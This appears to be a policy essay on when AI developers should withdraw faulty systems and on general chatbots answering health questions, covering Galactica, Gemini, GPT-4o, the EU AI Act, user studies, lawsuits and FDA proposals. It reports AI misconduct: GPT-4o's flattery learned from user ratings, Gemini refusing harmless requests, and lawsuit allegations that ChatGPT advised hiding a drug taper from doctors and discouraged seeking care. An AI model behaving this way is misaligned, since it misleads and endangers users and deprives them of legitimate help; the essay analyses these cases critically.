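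A rollback is often the best remedy for a bad update because the developer already knows how the previous version behaves. But it also restores that version's faults, and it works only if the developer has kept the version ready to run. A first release has no earlier version to restore, so the developer has to pause all or part of the system. Google, for example, removed its AI summaries from some health searches.

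These methods work because the developer controls the servers. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the file of parameters that lets other people run the model on their own computers. Each copy works without a connection to the developer and keeps working if other copies are deleted. The developer can take down its own download page and offer a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch, and it may never learn how the old copies behave.

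A developer may be unable to withdraw a model once others can download it. After Meta closed the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, anyone could still use the model's code, as Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Meta was more careful with its next model, Llama, requiring researchers to fill in a form to get access. But a week after the release, someone posted a download link to the weights on the forum 4chan, according to VentureBeat (2023).

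A developer that plans to publish a model's weights cannot count on correcting the model later, so it owes users more testing before release. It could run the model on its own servers for some months and publish the weights only after unexpected outputs have become rare. Publication does have advantages, because outsiders can study the model and no company can take it away from people who depend on it.

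### Three failures and a retirement

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained why the company had paused one feature of its Gemini app. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account of a failed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The table compares these two cases with Galactica and with OpenAI's later retirement of GPT-4o.

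| Case | What the company released | What went wrong | Who noticed | How long withdrawal took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, November 2022 | A public demo of a model trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers | Convincing but false science, and some offensive text | Researchers and other users | Three days from launch |
| Gemini, February 2024 | A feature that made images, including images of people | Historically inaccurate people, and refusals of harmless requests | Users, whose examples spread online | About three weeks from launch, but only days after the images went viral |
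| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A new version of a model already in use | Flattery, and encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | Some testers before release, then many users | Three days from full release to the start of the rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| GPT-4o retirement, February 2026 | A model in ChatGPT since May 2024 | No new failure, but few people still chose it | Not applicable | 15 days from announcement |

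The kind of fault Galactica had was foreseeable. Snoswell and Burgess write that the risks of language models were already well understood. When they asked Galactica about their own fields, it used the right jargon but mixed up the details of related algorithms, so only an expert could have caught the errors. Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, tweeted after the closure: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He was blaming the critics for finding a fault that Meta should have looked for.

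A year later Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had closed the Galactica demo to avoid misleading people, and had probably misjudged what they would expect of it. She also said that Galactica made things up less than other models did. ChatGPT opened two weeks after Galactica closed, also made things up, and stayed open. OpenAI had at least admitted this weakness in its announcement, while Meta had advertised that Galactica could summarise academic literature and write scientific code. If Pineau was right about the errors, public expectations rather than accuracy decided which system stayed available.

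Google's failure began with an attempt to correct the faults of earlier image generators. Raghavan explains that the company had tuned its own generator to avoid those faults and to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players. The tuning did not account for requests where a range makes no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. A developer therefore has to test and monitor a correction as carefully as any other change.

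Google paused the generation of images of people on the Thursday of the week the pictures went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Raghavan apologised, explained the causes and promised extensive testing before the feature returned. He would not promise an end to embarrassing or inaccurate results, but he did promise that Google would "take action whenever we identify an issue". This honestly states what a developer can offer when it cannot predict outputs. But the public identified this issue, so the value of the promise depends on Google's own monitoring.

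The GPT-4o update is the most useful case because OpenAI published the warnings it had discounted. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no test for it in the release process. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and now says this was the wrong call.

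OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy before starting a full rollback on Monday. By then there were widespread reports of the chatbot supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025). Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, it would have harmed 5,000 people.

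OpenAI had predicted that flattery could be an issue, even though, as it wrote, "We can't predict every issue." The testers' unease should have been enough to delay the update, because users already had a working version and would only have waited longer for a slightly newer one. A developer should need much less evidence to hold back an update than to shut down a system that people are using.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems like this, even when the measurements look good and the only evidence against release is testers' judgment. It also promised to announce small updates, which it had not done in April. Announcing updates is more honest and also helps with monitoring, since users who know that the model has just changed are more likely to report that it is behaving strangely.

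### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act turns some of these duties into law, mostly for high-risk systems. *Article 72* requires developers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under *Article 20*, a developer that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell deployers. If the system presents a risk, the developer must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The duty to withdraw applies only when a system breaks a rule, so it may not cover a new harm that no rule yet addresses.

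Developers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* normally allows up to 15 days after the developer or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. After a death, the developer has to report as soon as it suspects a link between the system and the death, and it may send an incomplete report first. The authorities then have seven days to take measures, which may include a recall, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

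While investigating, the developer must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. A developer that rolls back a faulty version should therefore keep a copy of that version.

The European Union's AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the AI Act's corrective-action rules to December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The incident-reporting duty formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so the duty seems to cover few systems so far. Most high-risk systems released before the new dates will stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly.

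For a general chatbot, other parts of the Act matter more. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose a "systemic risk", have had to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible remedies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have one less reason to keep quiet. The Commission can also ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*).

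A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 also applies to ordinary systems. It covers systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if a developer never intended such images, it may not release a system for which they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" unless it has reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that it observes or that people report. The ban therefore requires only that this kind of image be foreseeable, not the particular images a system makes. The regulation's recitals suggest ways for developers that run their own systems to track and report misuse while complying fully with privacy law. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the developer released the system, and the recitals give open-source releases as an example. This is realistic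 because nobody can recall published weights, but it makes the safeguards built in before publication more important.

None of this would clearly oblige a developer to stop a general chatbot from answering dosing questions after one child's overdose. The product liability directive gives the developer a financial reason to do so, but the decision is mostly the developer's.

### What should trigger withdrawal

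A single death is a strong reason to act, though not always to withdraw the whole system. Suppose a chatbot gives its first known fatal answer after ten days and 400 million conversations. For one failure in *n* conversations, a calculation like the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4.7/*n* on the failure rate. The true rate could therefore be almost five deaths every ten days, so the developer should not assume the first was a fluke.

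How much a developer should switch off depends on what the pause would cost. In the earlier example, 100,000 parents a month ask about children's doses, a correct answer is worth €2, and a serious error costs €20,000. A week without those answers costs about €47,000, so the pause is worthwhile if it would prevent three serious errors. Closing the whole chatbot for that week would cost €140 million if the average conversation is worth 50 cents. A developer should therefore be more willing to pause one subject than the whole chatbot, but it can pause one subject only if it has built the system to allow that.

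For less serious harms, the failure rate is a better trigger. The developer can set a limit for each subject before release, such as the 0.01% worked out earlier for children's doses, and withdraw answers on that subject if monitoring shows a higher rate. The developer also has to allow for unreported failures. If only one harmed user in 100 complains, ten complaints probably mean about 1,000 cases.

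A developer can decide whether to withdraw a system by checking whether the developer can reproduce the fault, find out which subjects and versions it affects, and show that a repair works. If the developer can't tell how far the fault extends, it should pause more of the system. These checks are more practical than withdrawing a system whenever its behavior can't be fully explained, because that rule would apply to every language model.

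A developer should not wait until it can explain a fault before acting. On 28 April, OpenAI began rolling back an update that gave flattering answers, and four days later it still called its account of the causes an "early assessment". If it had kept the update running until it understood the causes, more people would have received those answers. The explanation matters more when a developer wants to bring a feature back, because without it the developer may only have hidden the fault.

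Developers should write these triggers down before release and give the decision to someone who is not responsible for the launch. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' vague doubts against good test results and an update that was ready to release, and under those conditions developers tend to override the doubts.

### What developers owe people who depend on a system

Withdrawing a system can also harm users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours, after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some told the company that they needed more time to move creative work to another model, or that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that others had grown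 attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered similar warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If 100 million people used ChatGPT daily, that would be 100,000 people, including many of those to whom the model mattered most.

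The users' attachment would not have justified keeping a dangerous model running, and it may have come partly from the agreeable manner that makes a chatbot's advice worse. But the developer designed and sold that manner, so it bears some responsibility for users' dependence and should not cut them off more abruptly than it has to.

People who had confided in GPT-4o got 15 days' notice of its retirement from ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave no safety reason for hurrying. Outside programmers could still build apps on the model, according to the company's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI had announced the retirement of its GPT-5 models three months ahead, as Thurrott reports in *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Business and education customers can also switch on some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's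 *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. GPT-4o's users had perhaps been on notice since August that the model might go, but its return had also given them a reason to think it would stay.

The notice a developer owes depends on why it is withdrawing the system. If the system is hurting people, the developer owes users no notice, only a prompt explanation and somewhere else to turn. If the developer is merely replacing an old model, three months' notice seems a reasonable minimum, since OpenAI gave that much for GPT-5. During that time, users should be able to save their conversations and try the replacement alongside the old model. The announcement should appear in the chat, where the people affected will see it, and tell anyone who is distressed how to reach a person.

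Running an old model for longer costs money and means monitoring one more system for faults. OpenAI couldn't do that forever for 0.1% of its users, but it could have done it for another ten weeks. Longer notice would have been wrong if the model was harming the people most attached to it. In that case OpenAI should have said so, because users who miss a model they think was harmless will look for another chatbot just like it.

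## When people ask a general chatbot about their health

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each week, a figure cited in *Emerging shadow health systems*, a policy brief on European law (van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026). If one in 100,000 of them got an answer that did serious harm, that would be more than 2,300 people a week. ChatGPT is a general chatbot that people also use to write emails and find recipes. Its developer owes people who ask about their health the same kinds of care as other users, but several features of health make these duties stricter.

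A company can refund the cost of a missed flight, but medical errors can cause irreversible harm, such as a stroke. Compensating users and correcting errors afterwards are therefore poor substitutes for testing and restricting the system beforehand.

Patients often cannot check an answer either. Pollard could have looked at a consulate's website, but a man with chest pain cannot learn from a website whether his pain comes from a muscle or a blood clot, so it isn't fair to tell him to verify the output himself. The developer has a stronger duty to keep such an answer from sounding more certain than it is, and to name someone who can check it.

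Illness also weakens judgment, because people who are in pain or afraid want the problem to be over. Yang and Xu (2026) argue in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* that safety cannot rest on the vigilance of individuals who lack time and expertise. They write mainly about hospitals and clinics, but their argument applies more strongly to someone alone at home. It supports a duty on developers to design the system so that even a careless or frightened user gets a safe result.

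A falsely reassuring answer can harm users by delaying care. Reassured users don't complain, so the developer won't learn of the mistake from user reports until it is too late. Developers therefore have a stronger duty to make the chatbot ask questions before it reassures anyone, and to look for false reassurance in tests and monitoring. But they can't have the chatbot send everybody to a doctor. Sending an extra 1% of those 230 million people would add 2.3 million appointments a week.

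Finally, a patient who reads a reply that sounds like a doctor's may assume that somebody has accepted a doctor's duties to take a history, keep confidences and answer to a licensing body. A developer should perform the duties it can, for example by having the chatbot ask about other medicines and by keeping conversations private, and should tell users which duties nobody is performing.

Not every health question is dangerous. A chatbot can explain what "hypertension" means about as safely as a dictionary can. Developers owe users more when the answer is likely to lead them to act or put off acting.

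### A knowledgeable model and a user who is no better off

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when the public asks chatbots about health. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. The researchers then gave 1,298 British adults up to two scenarios each. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

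When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They did about as well as the control group at choosing a response but worse at naming conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group.

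In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users had left out important facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, and that the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users also had trouble picking out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct.

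Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A developer could easily miss these problems in its own tests. The models generally did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% on the questions while the result with real users was below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Developers therefore owe it to users to test a system with real people before promoting it for health.

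The study is limited because its participants were not ill and its models date from 2024. Today's models have much more medical knowledge and may respond with better questions. But greater knowledge can't make up for a symptom that the user never mentions, so it would be a mistake to assume that the gap has closed until someone repeats the experiment with newer models. People underestimated how urgent the condition was whether or not they used a model, so the results don't show that chatbots made their decisions more dangerous.

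### Believing bad advice and rejecting good advice

A user who gets a clear answer still has to judge it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people judged a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them. They rated as valid 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI answers as the doctors' answers.

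The title overstates the study's finding on accuracy, because the physicians who sorted the answers knew that AI had written them. Six other physicians who graded the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label suggests. The study better supports the narrower conclusion that lay readers can hardly tell from a single medical answer whether experts would approve of it.

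People may also reject correct advice. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed this in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, a study of 200 adults at a large workplace in Bangalore. They chose three complaints that Indian doctors often treat more aggressively than guidelines recommend: a cold, a toddler's viral diarrhoea and a tension headache. Participants read pairs of chats that reached the same correct diagnosis but recommended different treatments. One chatbot followed the guidelines, suggesting rest and fluids for the cold, for example, while the other recommended what many local doctors would, such as antibiotics.

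Of the first 100 participants, 54% mostly preferred the chatbot that overprescribed. One participant explained, "Action is better than doing nothing." The 54% is too close to half to count as a real majority, but it means correct advice had no clear advantage. People with less schooling were more likely to choose the overprescribing chatbot.

For another 100 people, the researchers added a brief explanation to the correct advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. This time 85% mostly preferred the correct advice. The participants were choosing between screenshots, so nobody knows how many would follow the advice when ill. One who disagreed with a recommendation said it is hard to weigh facts "when the body is in pain". Another said "If it is a technology, it will not say wrong things" and saw no need for a chatbot to explain its advice.

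These results suggest that training a medical chatbot on users' ratings is risky. A developer that rewarded the answers people preferred could teach its model to recommend antibiotics for colds, much as thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The explanation also shows that developers sometimes have a duty to make an answer more convincing. When an answer is right but unwelcome, a sentence giving the reasons for it may do more good than any statement of doubt.

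### The benefits

Pal, Wangmo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies from 2023 and 2024 in *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information*. The studies mostly found chatbots' answers reasonably accurate, readable and detailed, though less accurate on complex questions. Health professionals made most of the judgments, and only three studies involved patients. So there is decent evidence that even early chatbots could explain a condition or an operation well, but little evidence about whether these explanations made patients healthier.

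A fair comparison also depends on what the user would have done otherwise. Raghunath and colleagues cite a study of 13 large Indian hospitals in which up to 45% of prescriptions departed from standard recommendations. A chatbot that follows those recommendations could do better. It is also available at night, costs little or nothing, and can explain a test result repeatedly. For someone who would otherwise guess, a system that is right most of the time may be a large improvement.

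But the people who have the most to gain from a chatbot are also the most exposed to its mistakes. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik point out that a well-off user may consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor, who can then correct its mistakes, while someone without access to a doctor may have only the chatbot. Suppose a system gives dangerous advice in one case in 1,000, and doctors catch 90% of these errors. A million users with doctors would be left with 100 uncaught errors, and a million without would be left with 1,000. This difference alone doesn't justify refusing to help the second group, who may have nowhere else to go, but the developer does have to test the system as if nobody will correct its mistakes.

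### The disappearing disclaimers

As chatbots became better at medicine, they almost stopped telling users that they were not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted how many answers included an explicit statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share was 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, and averaged 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

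The fall is real but easy to misread. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, so a model that replaced "I am an AI" with "call your doctor today" would score worse on their measure while giving more useful advice. They also reached the models through the programming interface, where a notice printed under an app's chat box would not appear. Their figures for medical images are less reliable. They report an average of 1.05% for 2025, although one of the four models from that year, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type.

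Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer. Like any standing notice, this would not help users decide which answers to doubt. They also recommend that the wording depend on how serious the case is, which makes more sense.

The uneven distribution of disclaimers across topics is more worrying than their decline. Across all the models and years, only 2.5% of answers about medicines and drug interactions included one, the lowest share of any category. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medicines. Returning to the disclaimer rates of 2022 would therefore still leave almost everyone who asks how to stop taking a drug without a disclaimer.

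### Two lawsuits

Bowen Wan, a Seattle software engineer with severe epilepsy, took lamotrigine to prevent seizures. She died in February 2026. On 27 October her parents sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Their complaint says she cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero, EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

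No court has tested these claims. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) gives the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also occur in people who take their medicine, so causation may be hard to prove. According to an AI-written summary of the article, doctors called the taper unsafe and said it could trigger seizures.

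If the allegations are accurate, the developer could have foreseen this kind of error. People often want to stop taking drugs, and a developer can test how its model responds to requests for a lamotrigine tapering schedule. But Wan's use of ChatGPT was unusual. The Straits Times reports that she sent it more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, or over 200 a day. Short tests would reveal little about how a model behaves with someone who uses it this heavily. The alleged advice to hide the taper would be the worst part, because it would have kept the people most likely to catch the mistake from knowing about it. A developer doesn't need to predict the drug or dose to train its model never to advise hiding a change of medicine from the doctor who prescribed it.

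The other case concerns delayed treatment. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. One line was "God did not design your body to endlessly fail," according to Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice*.

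That sentence contains no medical claim that a fact-checking program could mark as false. If Winters's account is right, the harm came from comforting him in language he trusted when he needed a hospital. A developer that tests only for wrong facts would miss this harm. The situation was easy to foresee, since a pulmonary embolism was among the ten everyday scenarios that Bean and colleagues used. Testers could describe its symptoms as a religious, an anxious and a stoical user would, and count how often the model tells each one to seek care.

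Both suits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. This accusation depends less on foreseeability than a negligence claim does, because it concerns the kind of service the company provided. One difficulty for the accusation is that anyone may publish general medical information, such as a book on epilepsy. A schedule written for one woman, starting from her own dose, looks more like a doctor's work, but legislators wrote the licensing rules for human practitioners, and it is unclear how the courts will apply them to a chatbot.

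### What companies promote and what they disclaim

In response to Winters, OpenAI said it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News. In its terms, OpenAI also tells users not to treat the output as their only source of truth. Yet in January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health in the United States, a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and health apps. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik report that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's Fitbit have started similar projects.

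These positions are technically consistent, since a person can use a chatbot to understand a blood test or prepare for an appointment and still see a doctor. But a company that invites people to upload their records should expect them to ask what to do next, and some will act on the reply. A sentence in the terms will not prevent this if the product's design encourages it.

The connected records could make the advice safer, because many of the users in Bean and colleagues' study left out facts that the model needed. A system with access to a diagnosis of epilepsy and a prescription for lamotrigine doesn't depend on the user to mention them. A developer could fairly blame missing information for a bad answer if the user had said only that they wanted to stop "a tablet", but not if the software had read the prescription in the user's record.

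Records do not make the model itself more reliable. According to van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, ChatGPT Health runs on the same underlying model as ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluates it with HealthBench, a set of tests based on criteria from physicians. That is better than general testing, but the results from Bean and colleagues cast doubt on whether any such benchmark can predict what patients will do with the answers. The medical setting and personal detail are also likely to make users trust the answers more. A developer that adds a health feature should therefore show that accuracy with real users has risen at least as much as their trust.

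The developer also takes on something like a doctor's duty of confidentiality. OpenAI says that it keeps health chats separate, with extra encryption, and does not train its models on them. But a doctor's duty comes from law and professional rules, while a company's promise depends largely on a contract and a privacy policy. Users also have reason to ask what happens to that promise if the company is sold.

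### The gap in European rules

Under the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation, software needs clinical evaluation, risk management and monitoring after release if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that the maker's intention determines whether the regulation applies. A company can therefore describe its chatbot as a source of general information, add a disclaimer, and argue that the chatbot is not covered, even if millions of people use it for diagnosis.

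The same step also affects how the AI Act applies, van Kolfschooten and Petročnik explain. The Act generally classes AI in medical devices as high-risk, which brings extra duties. A chatbot that is not a medical device usually avoids these duties, which have been postponed until August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models still apply, but they do not require a company to show that its medical answers are safe or effective. General product safety law covers health risks but has no standards for chatbots yet. Consumer law forbids misleading claims but mainly protects people's money.

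Disclaiming a medical purpose protects a company less after someone is injured. Under the EU's product liability directive, courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, whatever purpose the maker declared. OpenAI could hardly call medical use unforeseeable when it publishes the number of people who ask about their health. A company that disclaims a medical purpose may therefore still be liable for medical harm. This gives it a financial reason to be careful, but no regulator checks the system before patients use it.

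One good reason to consider a maker's intention is that if use alone turned a product into a medical device, search engines and encyclopedias would need clinical trials. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik propose a narrower rule, which would presume a medical purpose when software processes clinical-grade health data and produces personalised guidance, unless the maker shows otherwise. This rule would probably cover ChatGPT Health. It might not cover an ordinary chatbot when someone types "I take 400 mg of lamotrigine", and Wan could only have been using an ordinary chatbot in 2025.

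A stricter rule for health features alone could also backfire. As of June 2026, OpenAI had not offered ChatGPT Health in the EU, Britain or Switzerland. People there can still ask standard ChatGPT the same questions, and it answers with the same underlying model but without their records. Rules based on what the developer knows about actual use would avoid this. If a company knows from its own figures that many people ask its chatbot about medicines, a regulator could require evidence of safety on that subject without requiring it for recipes.

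### One request: "How do I stop this drug?"

Suppose 1,000 people ask a general chatbot this question without naming the drug, and 700 of them take a drug they can safely stop the same day. The other 300 take one they should reduce gradually or only with a doctor's help, and stopping suddenly could be fatal for 20 of them.

If the chatbot simply answered, "You can usually just stop," the advice would be right for 700 people and dangerous for 300. A general tapering plan would be safer on average, but it might still be wrong for the 20, and it would look tailored to them.

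A warning against stopping a drug suddenly takes little space and belongs in the first reply, when it is not yet clear who is at risk. The warning is weak on its own because most readers don't need it, and people who once stopped a drug that was safe to stop may ignore it the next time.

Asking which drug the user takes is the most useful step, because the reply separates most of the 700 from the 300. If answering takes ten seconds, all 1,000 people together spend less than three hours on it. The chatbot should also ask why the user wants to stop. Lamotrigine, for example, can cause a dangerous rash. A user who has just developed one needs urgent medical advice, and a standard instruction to keep taking the tablets could be wrong. Some users will ignore the questions or get the drug's name wrong, so the chatbot should treat an unidentified drug as a risky one.

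Once the chatbot knows that the drug is lamotrigine, it should tell the user whom to call and when, as in "Call the clinic that prescribed it before you change the dose," because "Consult a healthcare professional" is easy to skip. Someone without a doctor may be able to ask a pharmacist or a free helpline. The developer also has to test these referrals, since in one of the British conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

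Refusing the whole subject would withhold a useful answer from 700 people to protect 300, and some of the 300 would then stop the drug suddenly on their own. Google took a narrower approach when it removed its AI summaries from some health searches. That works for a search engine, which still shows links to other pages, but a chatbot that refuses may leave the user with nothing. For lamotrigine, it makes more sense for the chatbot to withhold only the schedule and still explain why stopping is risky, describe the warning signs and help the user prepare for the call.

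The best objection to this partial refusal is that some people will stop taking the drug whatever anyone advises, and a gradual taper is usually safer than a sudden stop. A doctor who couldn't change a patient's mind might well help with a taper. But the doctor, unlike the chatbot, could examine the patient, prescribe another drug and arrange to see them again in a week. A schedule from the chatbot may also persuade undecided people to stop. The chatbot can provide much of the benefit by explaining that a sudden stop is especially dangerous and urging the user to stay on the current dose until they have spoken to the clinic.

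The user may come back a week later and write that they are down to 300 milligrams and feel fine. A model that tends to agree with people may congratulate them and suggest the next reduction. It should instead treat the message as a new warning sign, ask about seizures and missed sleep, and urge the user to call the clinic that day. A developer can test this sequence by having volunteers play the patient over several days and counting how many decide to call.

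## Systems offered for clinical care and mental health support

A company that sells a chatbot to help patients taper off epilepsy drugs has declared a medical purpose, so it cannot call the chatbot a source of general information. The chatbot falls under the rules for medical devices, which generally require evidence that a product is safe for its declared purpose before anyone uses it. A user injured by a general chatbot has to find evidence about its safety after the injury.

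The declaration also involves other people with duties to the patient. A hospital decides whether to buy the system and how staff will use it, and a doctor may check the system's answers before they affect anyone. The developer may therefore hope that they will catch the answers it did not foresee. How far the developer can rely on them depends on what they can see and how much time they have.

### What device regulators require

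Device regulators traditionally expect a manufacturer to specify what its software should do with each input and then test that it does so. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote in an August 2026 discussion paper that methods developed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may be inappropriate for generative systems, Digital Health Insights reports.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes ranking each function by how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be and by how directly the function leads to action. It lists four levels of action, which the table applies to the epilepsy chatbot.

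| Level | Example for a patient who takes lamotrigine |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explains why stopping suddenly can cause seizures |
| Directs action | Gives a schedule for reducing the dose |
| Takes action under a clinician's supervision | Changes the prescription once a doctor approves |
| Acts autonomously | Changes the prescription without approval |

A chatbot can move from the first level to the second within one conversation. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks an output can direct action even if it avoids words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. That seems right, because a patient who has the schedule can start following it that evening. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*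 (2026) reports that functions patients use directly may also need stronger controls, since patients are less able to spot errors.

The FDA is considering a testing approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first run the finished device through standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, for example with people playing patients, or by running the device on real cases without letting it affect anyone's care. The second step is needed because models that did well on exam questions often failed to help real users in Bean and colleagues' study of the British public.

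Exams are a weaker test of language models than of doctors. An examiner can ask a medical student about a hundred conditions and infer a good deal about the rest, because someone who handles the hard cases can usually handle the easy ones. A language model may get a hard case right and then fail an easy one that is worded differently. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* that high average accuracy can coexist with serious omissions and missed referrals. If 10 of 1,000 test cases are strokes, a system that misses every stroke can still score 99%. Regulators should therefore set a separate pass mark for each dangerous type of failure.

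The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The trade makes more sense for errors that a doctor can correct, such as an unnecessary appointment, than for fatal ones.

None of this is binding yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. It notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance some years later. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA's new discussion paper drew more than 500 comments.

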